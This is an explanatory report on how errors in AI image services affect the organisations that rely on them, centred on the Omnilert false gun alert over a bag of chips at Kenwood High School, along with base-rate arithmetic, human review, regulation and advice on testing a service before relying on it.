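In all eleven collections of pictures, speech and text, the services failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to the services did little to reduce these joint failures. When one service improved, only about 10% of the items it newly got right were ones that both of the others had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on.

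These tests did not use rotated pictures, on which the services may differ more, as docTR and Gemini 2.5 Flash did on receipts. A customer can find out by running the paired test on two services and counting the sideways photographs that both get wrong. If each service is wrong on 24% of them and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 6%. If both are wrong on 20% instead, the second service can correct the first on at most 4% of the photographs.

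The comparison also needs a question with a single correct answer, such as the total on a receipt. Cummaudo and colleagues found that labelling services often disagree even when all of them are right. A program that sent every disagreement to a person would therefore send nearly every image.

### Sending pictures to a person

Human review is a good last resort for rotated pictures, but the time it takes depends on how many the program sends. At ten seconds each, the 2,430 photographs set aside in the threshold example would take nearly seven hours to review, and 250 sideways photographs would still go through unchecked. Sending pictures that are untagged, or whose copies get different results, may work better than sending those with low scores.

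If the person who took the photograph is still there, the program can prompt them to take another, with an instruction such as "turn the phone upright". This can be cheaper than review, and it also works for blurred or badly framed pictures, which an orientation corrector cannot fix.

The customer should also have someone check a random sample of the answers the program accepted, because an error that recurs on every copy of a photograph and in a second service would otherwise go unnoticed.

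## What follows for an organisation that acts on the answers?

An organisation that acts on a service's answers needs to know the consequences of each kind of error, who will notice it and whether anyone can undo it. Error rates don't provide this information, because the same rate can be a nuisance in one kind of work and a danger in another.

### The same error rate in four kinds of work

If four organisations each send 1,000 pictures a day to a service that gets 2% of them wrong, each organisation receives 20 wrong answers a day.

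The first organisation runs a photo library. Someone who searches for geese and finds a swan in the results scrolls past it. A goose photograph missing from the results is harder to notice, but usually the only consequence is that nobody uses it.

The second is an insurer that uses the service to read receipts. If the service misreads a total, the insurer's program may pay the wrong amount without anyone looking at the receipt again. Simple checks, such as whether the items add up to the total and whether the date is in the future, catch many misreadings but miss the plausible ones.

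The third describes photographs for blind people, who often can't compare the description with the picture. A wrong description could spoil a meal if it confuses two tins of soup, or put someone in hospital if it confuses two medicines. The user can take a second photograph or ask a sighted person, but only if something in the answer makes them doubt it.

The fourth is a police force that checks camera images for guns. Its errors affect people who never chose the service and may not know it exists. A false alarm can send armed officers to someone who has done nothing wrong, and a missed gun can lead to deaths.

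### Ten thousand false alerts for one gun

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when its target is very rare. As an invented example, suppose a school district's cameras check 100,000 objects a day for guns, and the software wrongly flags one harmless object in 10,000. That gives 10 false alerts a day. If a real gun appears once every 1,000 days and the software always catches it, the district gets 10,000 false alerts for every true one.

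This comes from the base rate, which is how common guns are among all the objects checked. Here it is one in 100 million. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of guns that the software catches and *f* the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags, then

true alerts per false alert = (*b* × *c*) ÷ ((1 − *b*) × *f*)

which here is about 0.00000001 ÷ 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The table applies the same software to places where guns are more common.

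| Guns among the objects checked | True alerts per 100 million objects | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (the school district) | 1 | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 (perhaps a shooting range) | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 1% |

A high share of false alerts therefore doesn't show that a detector is poor. A program that flagged one object in 10,000 at random would also give the district about 10,000 false alerts in 1,000 days, but it would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of flagging the gun. To tell the two programs apart, the district would need to know what share of real guns each catches.

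The same caution applies to comparisons between products. Gaggle is a program that monitors what students write and store on school accounts. It raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and officials there judged almost two thirds of them to be of no concern, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). The share of false alarms was much lower than in the invented district, but worrying messages are also far more common than guns.

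False alerts still have consequences, which depend on who receives them. If a trained reviewer takes half a minute over each, the district's 10 a day will take five minutes. If reviewers wrongly pass 1% of them to the police, officers will respond to a harmless object every ten days, and to 100 harmless objects for every real gun.

A school district might reasonably send a reviewer any image with even a small chance of showing a gun. Omnilert, which sells gun-detection software to schools, explained its own policy by telling WMAR-2 News that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). But a threshold that suits a reviewer is much too low for sending armed officers, so the review has to work every time.

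### A bag of chips at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced Omnilert in 2023, software that searches images from the district's existing security cameras for guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* puts the number of cameras at over 7,000, while a state inspector later counted 9,500. The three-year contract costs $2.6 million, according to The Baltimore Banner.

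On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos, and the software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, agreed that the object resembled a gun and forwarded the image to the district.

The times below come from the district, except the dispatch time, which comes from a complaint the students later filed in court, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

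| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police officer who works with them review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

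According to the complaint, at least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says that police searched only one of the four and that the cancellation came after the search. The district's timeline, the inspector's report and the complaint all put the cancellation before the principal's call, so CBS probably has the order wrong.

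### How a cancelled alert reached the police

The district's safety department was supposed to review each alert and call the police only if it confirmed a threat. But the district also sent the alerts to other people "for awareness purposes". Fifteen people got the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The procedure therefore relied on the other recipients leaving the decision to the reviewers, even while looking at a picture of a possible gunman.

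Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the system after receiving several complaints about it. According to the Banner's account of its report, the principal received the alert as a text message with a link to a video, opened the link, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text message that cancelled the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

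The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, describes the same act as overriding the cancellation. That would be more serious, because it implies the principal knew about the cancellation. The district and the inspector both say the principal did not know.

Training was also patchy. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before switching the software on, but had no attendance records to prove this. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, UA.News's summary of an Ars Technica report, says the inspector found that Kenwood's principal had received no training on Omnilert.

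The inspector recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Sending alerts to fewer people would be the most direct way to reduce missed cancellations, because fewer people would need to see them. The district could also make the original link open a page marked "cancelled", so that nobody has to notice a second message.

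### What triggered the alert?

Omnilert and the inspector explain the error differently. A company spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The inspector reported that the software reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. Both explanations include how he held the object, so they may describe the same picture with different emphasis. Neither explanation involves a rotated picture.

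Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert's spokesman said it looked like a gun to most people, even once they knew what it was. The company would not release the image, citing its privacy policy, so the public can't judge. The district's reviewers decided within two minutes that there was no gun.

According to the complaint, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If the ratings were calibrated, nine in ten alerts rated at 90% would involve a real gun. But fewer than 1% of the district's alerts called for the police. Even if all of those involved a gun, at most about one alert in 90 could have a calibrated rating of 90%. A principal who reads "90%" as a probability and doesn't know how rarely the alerts are real could badly overestimate the danger.

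### What "99% false" means

Several news reports on the lawsuit say the inspector found that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* calls them "false positives that did not require a police response". The Banner's narrower account of the inspector's report says that the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required anyone to contact the police.

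An alert that doesn't require a call to the police isn't always a mistake by the software, which might have flagged a toy gun in a school play or a pistol on a police officer's belt. The share of alerts in which it made a real mistake, such as flagging a snack as a weapon, could therefore be somewhat lower than 99%.

Even if all of them were mistakes, the percentage alone would be a poor measure of the software, as the invented district shows. The number of false alerts per camera is more informative. Engel says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. Across 7,000 cameras, that is one per camera about every 19 months. Engel's figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and a low rate per camera wouldn't show that the software catches guns, which the district would have to test separately.

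### Was the alert biased?

Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses only moving objects, not race or gender. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, makes a similar argument in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, saying that its product poses no risk of bias based on skin colour because it stores no biometric data and does not recognise faces.

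This is weak evidence. The services in the *Gender Shades* audit didn't take skin tone as an input either, but they still made far more errors on darker-skinned women. A dark object may stand out less against a dark hand, for example, or the training pictures may show some groups holding guns more often than others. It is unknown whether either affects Omnilert's software. An organisation could find out by having people of different skin tones hold the same harmless objects in front of the same cameras and comparing the number of false alerts. Bias can also enter when people decide what to do about an alert. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and an organisation can't answer that by testing the software.

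### Replies and the lawsuit

At first, Omnilert told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that the system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review, and the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said much the same. They were right about the review, which cancelled the alert within two minutes. But parents care about whether the police come, and on that measure the software, reviewers and messages failed as a whole.

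The district later accepted the inspector's recommendations. It said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded school police officers of the procedure for alerts outside school hours. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to the district's Parkville High School, where officers moved students and searched the building but found no weapon, WMAR-2 News reported in *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

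On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, another school official and police officers. Their claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence. They also allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that, according to the suit, one officer told the students afterwards that "AI is not the best". The students want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

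No court has ruled on these claims. The district and the police declined to comment on the suit. Omnilert apologised to the students, said what happened to them should not have happened, and added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

### A gun outside the cameras' view

Omnilert was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed one student, wounded another and then killed himself. The software raised no alert about his gun.

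The company's chief executive said at the time that the software had not failed to recognise the gun, which was not visible because of where the shooter and the weapon were. The company later told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the shooter had not brandished the gun in view of "cameras running visual gun detection". It did not say whether the gun was in view of a camera without detection. The company now recommends switching detection on for every suitable camera. A school should therefore ask which of its cameras the software covers, as well as how many cameras it has.

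Gaps in camera coverage limit the share of guns that a system can catch, however good the model is. Suppose, using invented figures, that only 40% of the guns people bring into a school ever appear clearly on camera, and that the software recognises 95% of those. It will catch 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of the guns brought in. A vendor's test on clear pictures measures only the 95% recognition rate.

The 17 seconds also limit what an alert could have achieved. At Kenwood, the district's review took one to two minutes. A review of that length at Antioch would have ended after the last shot, unless the gun had been visible well before the shooting began. A school could speed up the review by skipping the second check, but at Kenwood only the second check got the answer right.

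A student whose arm was grazed by a bullet at Antioch later sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to Futurism, the student argues that Omnilert knew or should have known about the system's limits, yet advertised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". A spokesperson for the Nashville district, which had approved a $1 million contract in 2023, said the system works but not "in every instance, in every spot".

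### A clarinet that passed human review

After the Kenwood incident, software from a different company, ZeroEyes, mistook a clarinet for a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes analysts look at each suspicious picture before the company alerts a school or the police. Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this step apparently failed too, and the school went into lockdown.

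In a message to parents, the principal asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun, which would make the analyst's mistake easier to understand.

Human review catches fewer errors than its buyers might expect, because reviewers see only the pictures the software flags. The harmless objects it flags are the ones that look most like guns, which are also the hardest for a person to judge from a single picture. An analyst who thinks a missed gun is the worst possible outcome will forward the doubtful ones. At both Kenwood and Oviedo, the vendor's reviewers confirmed the software's alert. The Kenwood alert was cancelled only after a second group of people looked at it.

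A buyer could measure how well reviewers work by mixing pictures of known objects, such as clarinets, umbrellas and replica guns, into their normal work and recording how many they get wrong. Neither vendor's customers seem to have such figures. Seminole County Public Schools, the district that includes the Florida school, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 but gave reporters no count of real threats or false alarms. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", a total that excludes the guns it missed and the other objects it flagged.

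Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of such systems, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

### Who has to test, and who answers for errors?

In the United States, the clearest warning to customers of these services came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. False matches led staff to follow shoppers, search them or tell them to leave. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

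Rite Aid had bought the technology from other companies, but the FTC held the chain responsible for how it was used. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy or asked its suppliers about it, had filled its database with poor-quality pictures, had trained staff badly and had kept no record of how often matches were false. Such a record would have revealed a problem, because in one five-day period the system raised more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, all for the same picture of one person.

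The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a limited trial it had ended years earlier. A settlement does not bind other companies, but the law against unfair practices is not limited to face recognition. A shop that searched people because of another untested image service could face similar allegations.

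The FTC also acts against sellers. In 2024 it settled with Evolv, whose entry scanners had failed to stop a student from bringing a hunting knife into a school in Utica, New York. Undark reports that the settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts.

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties in advance, but only for certain uses. An AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list. The list includes identifying people by their faces at a distance, recognising emotions, and deciding who can get credit or public benefits.

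A provider of a high-risk system must make it suitably accurate and robust against errors, and must state its accuracy in the instructions. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow those instructions, monitor the system and assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. Where the deployer controls the input pictures, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An office that feeds sideways scans to a system built for upright ones might not meet that requirement.

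The Act's high-risk rules would probably not cover two of the four organisations at the start of this section, the photo library and the service for blind people. Whether they cover document reading depends on what the system does with the text. Copying a total from a receipt is a narrow clerical task, but a system that also decides whether someone can have a loan is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rules do cover police use of face recognition, and for most identifications at a distance, two trained people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Software that detects only guns doesn't clearly fit any item on the list, although it can lead to an armed response.

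A customer can also legally become a provider. If it uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose that the original provider did not intend, the provider's duties pass to the customer. This could happen to a lender that asked a multimodal model to judge borrowers from photographs of their homes.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also moved the duties for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to recognise emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

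### What to establish before relying on a service

Whatever the law requires, a customer should first test the service on pictures from its own work. The hypothetical school district could run the software for 30 days without acting on its alerts. At 10 false alerts a day, it would collect about 300, enough to estimate the daily rate to within about one alert. An insurer could run the service on recent receipts and compare its answers with the totals staff have already entered.

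A test that finds no errors doesn't prove that the service makes none. If an insurer checks 300 receipts and finds no errors, the service could still be getting about 1% of totals wrong, by the same arithmetic as for detecting an update.

Organisations need to stage tests for rare events, because the district can't wait 1,000 days for a real gun to appear. Staff could carry replica guns past the cameras when the students are away and the police have been informed. If the software caught the gun on all 60 passes in a test, it might still miss 5% of guns, since a detector with that miss rate would catch 60 in a row about one time in 20.

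The customer should then separate the results by kind of input. Receipts might be grouped into upright, sideways and slanted scans, with a paired test to show how much of the difference comes from rotation. Camera results should be grouped by location, time of day, lighting and the people in view. If 120 of the 300 false alerts came from one camera at sunset, moving that camera would remove most of those 120 at little cost. Results from small groups can mislead, though. If the 60 replica guns passed six entrances, ten at each, a camera that missed a quarter of guns would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

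The organisation also needs a fallback for when the service gives no answer, a doubtful answer or a wrong one. The insurer can have a person read the receipt, and a blind user can call a sighted volunteer. A school has to decide who may call the police, who may cancel an alert and how the cancellation reaches everyone who saw the original. It should rehearse these steps with false alerts, including one after school hours, when the usual staff have gone home.

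Finally, the customer should set a date for repeating the test and name someone to do it. The provider may update the service without notice, and the customer's own pictures may change too, as when a school moves a camera or an insurer starts accepting phone photographs instead of scans. The customer should also decide in advance which results would make it stop using the service, because that decision is harder once staff depend on the service and the contract has years left.
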